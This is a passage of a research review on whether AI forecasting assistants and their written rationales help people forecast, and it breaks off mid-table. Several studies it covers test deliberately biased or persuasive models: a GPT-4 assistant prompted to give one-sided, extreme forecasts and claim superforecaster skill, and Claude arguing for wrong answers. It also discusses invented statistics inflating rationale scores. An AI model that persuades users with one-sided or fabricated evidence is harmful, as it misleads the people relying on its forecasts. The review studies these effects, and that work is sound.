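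The typical tip still seems to have done more good than harm. Readers updated their forecasts after about one viewing in ten, and 85% of those updates improved accuracy. That figure overstates the tips' benefit, because some forecasts would have improved on a second look anyway and there was no control group to account for this. But readers struggled to pick out the tips that would help them most.

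The people who wrote the tips were also in another experiment, which randomly assigned them to be scored on accuracy, on reasoning process (half of that score came from readers' ratings), or on both. Readers rated tips from the process group higher than tips from the accuracy group, largely because they were longer and applied more of the training checklist. Readers also updated more often after seeing them, following 10.6% of viewings compared with 8.2%. But each update improved readers' accuracy by about the same amount, whichever group the tip's writer was in.

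The process group's own forecasts were worse. Their average forecast had a Brier score of 0.33 on the 0-to-2 scale, compared with 0.28 for the accuracy group. Rewarding people for explaining themselves well made them more persuasive but less accurate. Developers who train an AI assistant on users' ratings of its explanations could get the same result.

### AI-written rationales

The raters didn't know who had written a tip, so their preferences were for features of the text, and AI-written text can have the same features. The preference for length is a particular concern because an LLM can produce 600 words in seconds whether or not it has found useful evidence. Half of the tournament's rationales had 35 words or fewer, and the rated ones averaged 133. A person who writes much more than that has usually put effort into the question. Readers who know that an AI system wrote the text may give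 less weight to its length, but these studies didn't test that.

The features that go with accuracy are less likely to carry over to rationales written by LLMs. In the tournament, citing facts and base rates helped to distinguish people who had done the work from people who hadn't. But a developer can instruct an LLM to include a base rate, an opposing argument and the time remaining in every rationale, and those features would then appear as often with its bad forecasts as with its good ones.

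People's rationales can also come to look better without a detectable improvement in their forecasts. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 new forecasters randomly assigned to probability training with 199 who received none. The trained group's rationales contained more facts and more statistical reasoning, but in this sample their forecasts were no more accurate. Earlier analyses of the tournament found that training improved accuracy, so this small comparison doesn't show that the training failed.

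The LLM score was also most useful for identifying rationales that were vague, simplistic or based on gut feeling. Fluent AI rationales probably have these faults less often, so most would score in the upper part of the scale, where the score is a poor guide to accuracy. The "fact based" pattern requires details that can be verified, but not that anyone has verified them, so an invented statistic with a date and a source would count in a rationale's favour.

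Overconfidence and a mismatch between the reasons and the probability should still be useful warning signs, although these studies tested them only on people. If a rationale gives strong arguments on both sides but the forecast is 97%, something is wrong, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Readers can notice this mismatch only if they see both the rationale and the probability, and the tournament's raters didn't see both.

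A track record predicts a forecaster's overall accuracy better than their written rationales do. In the tournament, people's accuracy in one season correlated at 0.70 with their accuracy in the next, compared with 0.55 for the LLM score of their rationales. Developers can test an AI system on hundreds of questions before anyone relies on it, so its record should be easier to obtain than a person's. But users can't tell from a record which of today's forecasts is wrong. For single forecasts, the LLM score predicted accuracy slightly better than past performance did (0.16 against 0.13), so rationales can still provide useful information even when a forecaster's record is well documented.

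## The trial of GPT-4 forecasting assistants

Besides reading an AI assistant's rationale, a forecaster can ask it for a number, question the reasons behind that number, or have it criticise their own reasoning. *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such conversations improve forecasts, and whether it matters if the assistant forecasts well.

### Two forecasting assistants and a control group

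In November 2023, the researchers recruited 1,152 people on Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. They analysed the answers of the 991 who passed an attention check and engaged with their assistant. Each participant earned $5, and three people drawn at random from the top scorers won another $100. Everyone forecast the same six quantities for late December 2023 and could enter any number.

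The researchers randomly gave each person one of three chatbots, all with the same interface:

- The good assistant was GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier, with a prompt telling it to act as a superforecaster. It was to start from base rates, give the best arguments for and against its estimate, and often add a range of likely values.
- The biased assistant was the same model with a prompt telling it to ignore base rates, take an extreme position, mention only the evidence for that position, and try to convince people that it was a superforecaster.
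- The control group's assistant was DaVinci-003, a much smaller and weaker model whose prompt told it not to give forecasts.

GPT-4 Turbo had no internet access, and its training data ended in April 2023. Its reasons could therefore include background knowledge and a method, but not recent news such as the newspaper report in the coalition example.

To measure accuracy, the researchers took the distance between each forecast and the true value, limited the influence of the most extreme errors, and divided by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question. They had planned to apply the first of two limits on extreme errors only to the control group, but applied it to everyone because outliers were swamping the averages. They also asked both GPT-4 assistants for forecasts directly, without a human in the conversation. The table shows how far those forecasts were from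 the truth, and then the average error of the people in each group:

| Quantity | Good assistant's own forecast | Biased assistant's own forecast | Error with good assistant | Error with biased assistant | Error in control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones Transportation Average | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Arrivals in Europe by sea | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
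| Bitcoin's hash rate | 49% too low | 57% too high | 2.10 | 1.47 | 1.99 |
| Commercial flights | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.39 |
| AI papers on a preprint server | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Roubles per dollar | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Average of the six | | | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.89 |

### Why a bad forecaster helped people

People with the good assistant had errors 24% lower than the control group's, and people with the biased assistant had errors 28% lower. Both gains are far too large to be due to chance on these six questions. The difference between the two assistants was 0.04, with a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.11, so the trial didn't show that either helped more, even though the good assistant's own forecasts were closer to the truth on all six questions.

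Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that people benefited from going back and forth with a model that gave numbers and quantified its uncertainty, perhaps because this made them think harder. That can't be the whole explanation, because users of the biased assistant also improved, even though its prompt told it not to acknowledge any uncertainty.

A simpler explanation is that the biased assistant stopped people from making wild guesses. Plots in the paper show that most of its advantage came from fewer forecasts with errors at the upper limit. Someone who doesn't know whether the world's airlines operate thousands of flights or millions can learn a lot from a figure that is 46% too high. The measure of error also makes a 46% error look small, because it divides by a standard deviation inflated by the control group's wild guesses.

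This probably explains the odd result for flights. The good assistant's own forecast was only 4% too low, but its users had larger errors on average than the biased assistant's users. Some of the good assistant's users must have made large errors that they would have avoided by adopting its forecast.

The biased assistant would probably help less with probability forecasts, because probabilities leave less room for wild guesses. On the 0-to-1 Brier scale, where lower is better, a person who knows nothing about a yes-or-no question can answer 50% and score 0.25. If an overconfident assistant persuades them to say 95%, they will score 0.0025 when the event happens and 0.90 when it doesn't. Following such an assistant improves their average score only if it picks the right side more than about 72% of the time.

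### The Bitcoin question

Bitcoin's hash rate is the number of calculations the network's computers perform each second as they compete to add the next block of transactions. The question asked for this rate in trillions per second, and the answer was roughly 500 million. Many participants seem to have misunderstood the question, and some may have given the price of a bitcoin, then about $37,000. An answer of 37,000 is off by almost 500 million, so it scores about as badly as an answer of zero.

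The median forecast with the biased assistant was about 100,000 times as high as in the other groups. Its users were less than half as likely as the other groups to give a number that could have been the price of a bitcoin. The correct answer was enormous, so the assistant's tendency to exaggerate happened to suit this question.

The good assistant could have helped just as much, since its forecast was 49% too low and the biased assistant's was 57% too high. But if most of its users had adopted a forecast like that, their median could not have been so far below the other group's. The biased assistant may have presented its forecast more forcefully, or the good assistant may have qualified its forecast so heavily that people missed it. Both explanations are guesses without an analysis of the conversations.

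Schoenegger and colleagues repeated the analysis without this question. The average error was 0.40 with the good assistant, 0.47 with the biased one and 0.67 in the control group. According to the published abstract, that makes the good assistant's users 41% more accurate than the control group and the biased assistant's users 29% more accurate. The difference between the two assistants was now significant (p = 0.024).

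This second analysis, which drops the hash-rate question, is exploratory, meaning that the researchers decided on it after seeing the data. Being able to choose which question to drop gave them a better chance of getting the result they had predicted, that the good assistant would win, though they had an independent reason to distrust the hash-rate answers. Only five questions remain, and the biased assistant's users did better on two of them. Both assistants beat the control group with or without the hash-rate question, so that finding is much more secure than the ranking of the two assistants.

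### Better individuals and a worse crowd

The researchers had also predicted that the assistants would harm the crowd's joint forecast by making people's answers more alike. To test this, they calculated medians for each question and averaged them:

| | Good assistant | Biased assistant | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six questions (planned) | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Without the hash rate (exploratory) | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

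The biased assistant's crowd was the most accurate in the planned analysis but by far the least accurate when the hash rate question was excluded. In that second analysis, the 95% interval for its error was 0.27 to 0.31, compared with 0.12 to 0.18 for the control group. The good assistant's crowd did at least as well as the control group in both analyses.

The hash-rate question can reverse the order because the groups' errors on it differed so much. The averages imply an error of about 2.6 in the control group and with the good assistant, but only about 1.1 with the biased assistant. Spread over six questions, that gap of 1.5 lowers the biased assistant's average error by 0.25 relative to the others, which more than offsets its disadvantage on the other five.

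If we accept the exploratory analysis, the biased assistant improved people's forecasts on average but made the crowd's forecast worse. An invented example shows how both can happen. Five people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, first without useful help and then with an assistant that says 150:

| | Forecasts | Average individual error | Median forecast | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
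| Without useful help | 60, 90, 105, 130, 400 | 77 | 105 | 5 |
| With the biased assistant | 120, 130, 140, 145, 150 | 37 | 140 | 40 |

Most of the improvement in the average comes from correcting the person who would have said 400. That correction doesn't improve the median, which doesn't depend on how extreme that person's guess is. But the median moves when the other four people drift towards 150. Their original errors lay on both sides of the truth and largely cancelled out, while the errors they pick up from the assistant are all in the same direction.

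The paper's description of the calculation is ambiguous, so the figures might be medians of individual errors instead of errors of the median forecast. If so, the typical user of the biased assistant did worse than the typical person in the control group, even though its users did better on average. The example fits this reading too, since the median individual error rises from 30 to 40. Either way, the biased assistant seems to have prevented huge mistakes by a minority of users but moved many others away from reasonable answers.

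Schoenegger and colleagues are largely agnostic about the effect on crowds because the planned and exploratory results point in opposite directions. That is reasonable with only six questions. But a platform that uses medians should treat the exploratory result as a warning about biased assistants, though the same data give it no reason to worry about good ones.

### What the trial left untested

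Both GPT-4 assistants were prompted to give a forecast and an argument together, while the control group's assistant was prompted to give no forecast, so we can't tell whether people learned from the reasons or just used the number. Comparing the two GPT-4 assistants doesn't separate these effects either, because the good assistant gave balanced reasons for a moderate forecast and the biased one gave one-sided reasons for an extreme forecast. Participants also didn't record a forecast before talking to their assistant, so we can't calculate how much weight they gave its advice.

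Every group in the trial used a chatbot, because Schoenegger and colleagues wanted to rule out extra time spent on the questions as an explanation for the results. They acknowledge that LLM assistants could in principle make people less accurate than they would be alone, but think this unlikely. Others who cite the trial tend to omit that the comparison group also had an assistant. For example, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by Metaculus, reports only that the trial showed a 24–28% improvement when people get a GPT-4 Turbo assistant.

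The trial also had no group that used GPT-4 Turbo with an ordinary prompt, so it did not isolate the effect of the superforecasting instructions, which may have been small. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), only one prompt still had a significant effect in the main model after correction for multiple tests. A superforecaster had written that prompt, and it made the forecasts worse, so it may be easier to harm a model's forecasts with instructions than to improve them.

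The trial found no sign that weaker forecasters gained more than stronger ones, but it measured skill with only three events. An exploratory analysis that excluded the question about the hash rate suggested that the biased assistant was less helpful on hard questions. However, the researchers had classified only two questions as hard, including the one about the hash rate, so this finding rests on a single question about arrivals by sea.

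The models in the trial are also long outdated. In an earlier tournament, the original GPT-4 did not forecast significantly better than someone who gave no information. By summer 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). On the ForecastBench benchmark, the best systems are about level with superforecasters, according to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

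A stronger assistant should give better advice, but it may also forecast better alone than with a person's help. Schoenegger and colleagues point to chess, where humans could for a time improve a computer's play, before computers became much stronger than people. A trial of a current assistant therefore needs to compare the human-AI team with both the AI alone and the person alone.

### SAGE, a hybrid system from before LLMs

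An older trial did include people who saw no machine forecasts. In *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events*, Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) described SAGE, a platform that combined human forecasts with those of statistical models. They tested it in an IARPA-sponsored competition from April to November 2019, with 1,085 people recruited online and 398 questions.

A control group of 538 people used a separate platform without charts or machine forecasts. The other 547 used one of three versions of SAGE. The first showed historical data, the second added a statistical model's forecast, and the third also let people adjust the model. The model's forecasts extended the past pattern of a data series, such as an exchange rate, and were available for 177 questions. They came with a chart but no written argument, so comparing the first two versions comes close to testing the effect of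 sharing only a number.

Seeing the model's forecast made little difference to the average forecaster. People who saw it scored about 0.01 standard deviations better than those who saw only the data, and people who could adjust the model scored 0.05 better. The control group did slightly better on average than all three SAGE groups. Stronger forecasters may have benefited a little more, since the cutoff score for the top quarter was 0.07 standard deviations better with the model's forecast than with data alone. Benjamin and colleagues also report that skilled forecasters did better with machine forecasts than with historical data alone.

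SAGE's best combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.307 on the 0-to-2 scale, compared with 0.340 for the best combination of the control group's forecasts. But SAGE's combination also included the control group's forecasts, so it drew on about twice as many people. The researchers attributed about 31% of the advantage to a better method of combining forecasts. Adding SAGE's own human forecasters brought the total to 97%, and mixing in the machine forecasts directly added only about 3%. But some of the human forecasters had already seen the machine forecasts, so their full contribution may have been larger.

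### Newer trials with LLMs

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) compared people without an LLM, people with one, and LLMs alone. The main part of this pilot study had 78 students and other adults from Berkeley, California, in teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI, and 14 had access to one of four LLMs. Each team discussed ten questions from a pool of 30 on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, and each member then entered a forecast.

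These are the average Brier scores, converted to the 0-to-1 scale. Ming divided the people with an LLM into three groups after the event, according to how they had used it:

| Forecasters | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Adopted the LLM's answer with little reasoning of their own | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the LLM to check an earlier guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the LLM | 9 | 0.038 |
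| The four LLMs alone, on average | – | 0.055 |
| Polymarket's prices | – | 0.035 |

People who had an LLM averaged about 0.136 overall, only slightly better than people without one and much worse than the LLMs alone. Most people would therefore have done better by copying the assistant's forecast.

The nine people who reasoned back and forth scored better than the average LLM. They did not quite beat the market, although Ming describes them as matching or exceeding it. They also scored higher on measures of curiosity, intellectual humility and perspective-taking. But Ming did not assign people to styles, and those who would have forecast well anyway may have been more likely to question the model. Teammates also discussed the questions together, so the nine provide less evidence than nine independent forecasters would.

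People who used the assistant to check an earlier guess scored 0.317, worse than if they had answered 50% to every question. This seems to count against the advice to estimate first. Ming thinks they used the LLM to support their own reasoning instead of challenging it. If so, writing down a forecast before consulting an assistant may still be sensible, as long as the user doesn't then ask the assistant to confirm it. Nine people are too few to settle the matter.

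Ming also gave 30 other people a "Socratic" LLM that responded with questions instead of answers, to prompt their reasoning. Nine of them reasoned back and forth with it and scored 0.042. Those who Ming judged would otherwise have copied an answer scored 0.149, about the same as people without AI. Withholding the number therefore removed the benefit of copying it, without clearly making these people better forecasters. Participants rated their satisfaction with this version at about 1 or 2 out of 10. It ran on one of the weakest models and asked for users' reasons instead of giving its own, so it isn't a proper test of reasons-only sharing.

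A trial with executives had a less favourable result. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead. Çelebi (2025) explains in *AI made executives worse at stock picking* that participants first made a private forecast. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to consult ChatGPT or to talk in small groups, and everyone forecast again.

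ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average and became less accurate, while people who talked to one another lowered theirs by $2.20 and became more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

The accuracy result depends on one company's share price over one month. If the price ended up below most of the first forecasts, as the results suggest, almost anything that made people more optimistic would have made them less accurate. If Nvidia had soared that month, the same conversations with ChatGPT might have looked helpful. The change in optimism is better evidence because it doesn't depend on the later price. Çelebi lists ChatGPT's detailed, confident answers among the possible causes, but the trial didn't compare them with shorter or more cautious ones. The version of ChatGPT used in the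 trial also lacked current market data, which many assistants can now look up.

None of these LLM trials recruited people for their forecasting record. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that professional forecasters now use LLMs, but it supports the claim of a benefit with the 2023 trial of online participants. Much of that trial's result seems to come from preventing wild guesses. Professionals would gain little from this because they rarely make errors such as confusing a hash rate with a price. They might gain more if an assistant showed them evidence they had missed, or lose accuracy if its argument persuaded them to abandon a better forecast.

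## AI answers shown with and without reasons

None of the LLM trials compared an AI system's forecast alone with the same forecast plus its reasons. Researchers who study AI advice more broadly have often made that comparison, though mostly with questions that already have an answer. They look for over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance, which means rejecting its answer when it is right. Reasons that only make an AI more convincing will reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance.

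### Probability estimates with and without reasons

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) reports the experiment that most resembles forecasting. In it, 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. They saw 20 facts about each stranger, such as age and education, and earned a bonus that depended on their Brier score. The AI was a simple statistical model that had a Brier score of 0.178 by itself. Its reasons, given in a bar chart and in words, showed which facts had raised or lowered its estimate and by how much.

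| What people saw | People | Brier score (0-to-1 scale) | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| The AI's probability | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Its reasons | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Its probability and its reasons | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Its reasons, on request | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

Kornowicz had predicted that the last group would do best. This group used "evaluative AI", a proposed approach in which a system gives evidence for and against each option and leaves the conclusion to the user. Participants had to press one button to see the evidence for a high income and another to see the evidence against it.

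The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant (p = 0.154), and each person's score is noisy because it is based on only four estimates. The average score was 0.028 worse when the AI's probability came with reasons. Based on the spread of individual scores, the 95% interval for that difference is about 0.005 better to 0.061 worse. The reasons may have made no difference, but they are unlikely to have helped much.

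The last group's score shows how much chance can affect a result. Only 63% of the group opened the evidence for every estimate. People who pressed the buttons saw what the reasons-only group saw, and people who didn't were in the same position as those without AI, so one would expect the group's score to fall between 0.185 and 0.200, but it was 0.230.

The third row of the table is a rare test of sharing only the reasons, although participants could roughly work out the number by comparing the bars. They did about as well as people who saw only the number. Kornowicz also cites two experiments with more encouraging results. Gajos and Mamykina (2022) found that people made better decisions and learned more when they saw an explanation without a recommendation. Le and colleagues (2024) found that people classified house prices more accurately when they saw evidence for several options and no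 recommendation.

The income task has the form of a forecast, with a probability and a Brier score, but it involves no research or news. Participants already had all 20 facts, so the only new information in the AI's reasons was how much weight the model gave to each. The experiment can't show how much a rationale helps when it contains new evidence, like the newspaper report in the coalition example.

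Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, used a similar task with explanations written by an LLM. They asked 320 people to predict from a short profile whether a student had passed a course, or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Participants gave yes-or-no answers and learned the truth after each one, which forecasters rarely do.

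Accuracy was about the same in all four groups. People followed the AI's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations increased reliance less than the neutral ones, possibly because people found them overdone.

### Whether readers can check the reasons

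Researchers were debating the value of explanations before LLMs became common advisers. Bansal and colleagues (2021), as cited by Kornowicz, found that AI recommendations improved people's performance but that adding explanations didn't improve it more. Explanations also made people more likely to agree with the AI whether or not it was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) were more hopeful, arguing that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the likely benefit. This implies that explanations should reduce over-reliance if they make errors easy to spot. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argued that explanations help only when they let the reader verify the AI's answer, and that most don't. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the findings on explanations and reliance as conflicting.

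*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that checkable explanations help. The researchers gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose six questions that the AI got right and four that it got wrong, so its accuracy was 60%.

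| What students saw | Accepted the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and LLM explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The LLM's explanations added 24 percentage points to students' accuracy. About 16 of those points came from students accepting more right answers, and the other 8 came from students correcting more wrong ones. Only the students who saw these explanations did better than the AI alone. The probabilities helped little, perhaps because the model often gave very high probabilities to its wrong answers.

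A gap of 24 points is hard to dismiss, even though each group had only 20 students and they all answered the same ten questions. The paper also prints identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for correcting the AI's errors, so one of them is probably a misprint.

An LSAT question contains everything needed to solve it, so a reader can test each step of an explanation against the text. The answer to a forecasting question, however, depends on facts outside the question and on events that haven't happened yet.

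In Cohen and colleagues' other task, which resembles forecasting even less, students solved abstract puzzles by working out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They scored 25% alone and between 54% and 61% with the AI's answer, and nothing added to the answer made a significant difference to their scores. When the AI was wrong, students who saw an LLM explanation found the right answer 16% of the time, compared with 38% for those who saw the AI's probabilities, a difference just short of statistical significance.

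The puzzle results complicate the claim that people benefit from explanations they can check, because all the evidence was on the screen here too. Cohen and colleagues suggest that translating a verbal explanation into shapes takes effort. If so, an explanation has to be easy to check, not just possible to check, as Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument implies. However, the two tasks also used different AI models, and the LSAT explanations may have been better.

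In a smaller study with the same kind of puzzle, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the answer and was about 49% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed when they saw the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. In a probability forecast, such a rise in confidence without a gain in accuracy would worsen the Brier score on average, unless the person had been underconfident before.

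For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately chose participants who would struggle to check an AI's answers. They showed 125 high-school graduates AI answers to difficult maths and science problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and judged whether each was right. Some also saw the model's working (the text it generated before answering) or a summary of it. Others saw arguments written afterwards by a second model.

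| Reasons shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |
| Summary of the working | 66% | 51% | 15 points |
| Full working | 75% | 54% | 21 points |

People were more willing to accept both right and wrong answers when they saw an argument for the answer, but the increase was larger for right answers. Reasons may therefore be somewhat informative even to people who can't solve the problem themselves. However, each percentage comes from about 100 judgments, so a gap of less than about 14 points between two groups could easily be due to chance.

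These experiments suggest that explanations help when people can check them. The clearest benefit came from the task where checking was easiest, but no experiment here varied how easy an explanation was to check while keeping the task and the AI the same.

### What a reader can check in a forecast's rationale

Before the outcome is known, readers can verify much of the rationale but not the forecast itself. The table uses the coalition example, in which the AI system started with even odds and multiplied them by 4 for the threat to quit and by 3 for the newspaper report.

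| Part of the rationale | What a reader can check now | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Reported facts | Whether the newspaper printed the report, and what it said | Whether the newspaper's source was right |
| Base rate | How many coalitions fell after similar threats | Which past threats are similar enough to count |
| Reading of the question | Whether the rules count a resignation as a fall | How the organisers would treat a borderline case |
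| Arithmetic | Whether ratios of 4 and 3 lead to 92% | Whether 4 and 3 are the right ratios |
| Predicted course of events | Whether there is time for each step before December | How likely each step is |
| Completeness | Whether a search finds evidence on the other side | Whether anything important is still missing |

These checks can expose invented sources, old news and bad sums, but a rationale can pass all of them and still give the evidence the wrong weight. If the right ratios were 2 and 1.5, for example, the newspaper report and the threat would still be real, but together they would support a forecast of only 75%.

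Readers can check the evidence behind a forecast, as they could with the LSAT questions, but they can't easily check how much weight it deserves, just as they couldn't with the income estimates. None of these experiments gave people both a forecast's rationale and the means to check it, so it is still unknown how much such checks improve forecasts.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that explanations with links to sources can reduce over-reliance, although few people inspect the linked evidence.

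Even people who research an answer may become more convinced of a mistake. In one of two studies in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants saw long answers from GPT-4 and could research them online. After their research, they were more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. Confirmation bias may explain this. Someone who has just read that a government has a 92% chance of falling may search for signs that it will fall, and most political crises produce some.

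### Arguments on both sides

If one-sided reasons lead to over-reliance, giving arguments on both sides might reduce it. Recchia and colleagues tested this in their other study, in which 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants gave a probability before and after questioning an older OpenAI model. Half read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. Everyone knew that the model was right most of the time, and it was right on three of each person's four questions.

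Although the questions had known answers, the task resembled forecasting because participants gave probabilities before and after consulting an AI whose reliability they knew only roughly.

Participants who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't. The model alone scored 75%. The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but in an exploratory analysis they clearly improved it on the questions the model got wrong.

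The arguments also made people move less towards the model's answer. On average, people who had read them tripled the odds they gave to that answer, while the others multiplied the odds by about five. Tripling is about right for someone who starts from even odds and knows only that the model is right three times in four. Yet the people who had read the arguments had worse Brier scores, at 0.376 compared with 0.329. These scores are probably on the 0-to-2 scale, since on the 0-to-1 scale both groups would have done worse than by always answering 50%. Perhaps the average shift looked sensible because some people moved too far and others moved the wrong way. Measuring only the share of right answers would have missed the harm to people's probabilities.

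People found the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong. In 20 of these, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people noticed it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from its replies. So some people can find errors by questioning an AI about its reasons, which they can't do with a static rationale.

Palod and colleagues make the stronger claim that two-sided arguments were the only kind of explanation that improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their own figures don't support this. People who saw the model's full working distinguished right from wrong equally well, with a difference of 21 points in both groups. The two-sided arguments mainly made people more sceptical, so they accepted fewer answers, right or wrong, than people who saw the working.

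Whether scepticism helps depends on how often the AI is right. Two-sided arguments would lead to better judgments than one-sided arguments if the AI were right less than about 64% of the time, and to worse judgments if it were right more often. With an AI that is right 85% of the time, people would judge 69% of its answers correctly after one-sided arguments and 66% after two-sided ones. These estimates assume that people accept right and wrong answers at the rates in Palod and colleagues' table, however accurate the AI is. They are rough, because people would probably come to trust an AI more if it were usually right.

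Showing reasons with a forecast can also lead readers to count the same arguments twice. An AI system that gives an event an 80% chance should already have allowed for the reasons it might not happen, so a reader who lowers the 80% because of those reasons is counting them again. The reader should lower it only if the AI seems to have given those reasons too little weight, or if the reader knows of others.

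### When the persuasive forecast is wrong

An argument can change people's minds without telling them anything new. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate the plausibility of various answers to everyday questions, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. The ratings resemble rough probabilities. Because the questions needed only common sense, participants should have been hard to sway.

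Arguments for wrong answers raised their ratings by almost half a point, while arguments against right answers lowered their ratings by more than a full point. Right answers lost about a third of a point even when people read an argument for them. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people wonder whether it is in doubt.

Without arguments, people rated right answers 1.8 to 1.9 points higher than wrong ones. The gap was only 0.9 to 1.5 points among people who read an argument for the answer, an argument against it, or both. Every combination made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study with different participants, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference.

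*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion on a quiz that included real forecasting questions. Each participant answered ten two-option questions, at least three of them forecasts, and could win money for accuracy. The LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet chatted with some participants, arguing for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. For the forecasts, whose outcomes nobody knew yet, it argued for or against a recent trend continuing. Other participants chatted with a person who could earn money by persuading them.

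| Adviser | Accuracy when the adviser argued for the right answer | Accuracy when the adviser argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| LLM | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Person | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone were right 70.2% of the time. The LLM therefore raised accuracy more than a human adviser did when it argued for the right answer, and lowered it more when it argued for the wrong one. By these figures, an equally persuasive LLM that always argued for its own answer would improve people's accuracy if it was right more than about 55% of the time. These results pool all the question types, so the effect on the forecasting questions may have been larger or smaller.

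The LLM also increased people's confidence. Those who chatted with it were 79% confident on average, compared with 67% for those who took the quiz alone. But the chat group's two accuracy figures average only about 69%, slightly below the score of people working alone.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that newer AI models can be more persuasive than even highly skilled humans. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had spent about eight paid hours researching the topics. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The study measures only persuasiveness, because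 policy opinions have no right answer.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. When Hackenburg and colleagues made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it only tied with debaters who had since had extra coaching. The limits cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Readers in the forecasting tournament also preferred longer rationales. The AI systems in the newer study used fewer confident words such as "definitely" than people did, although Liu and colleagues had suspected that such words partly explained the AI's advantage.

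Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People were also barely more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). If the same is true of forecasts, an AI system could persuade people to accept a bad forecast by giving them a long list of poor evidence.

The AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. This decline does little to protect forecasters, who will often enter a number soon after reading the argument.

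A persuasive argument for a wrong forecast is harmful because the Brier score penalizes confident errors heavily. Suppose an AI system's argument moves a reader from 40% to 80%. On the 0-to-1 scale, the reader's score improves from 0.36 to 0.04 if the event happens and worsens from 0.16 to 0.64 if it doesn't. On average, the move helps if all the available evidence supports a probability above 60%, the midpoint between the two forecasts, and hurts if it supports a lower one.

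| Probability the evidence supports | Expected score at 40% | Expected score at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 45% | 0.25 | 0.37 |

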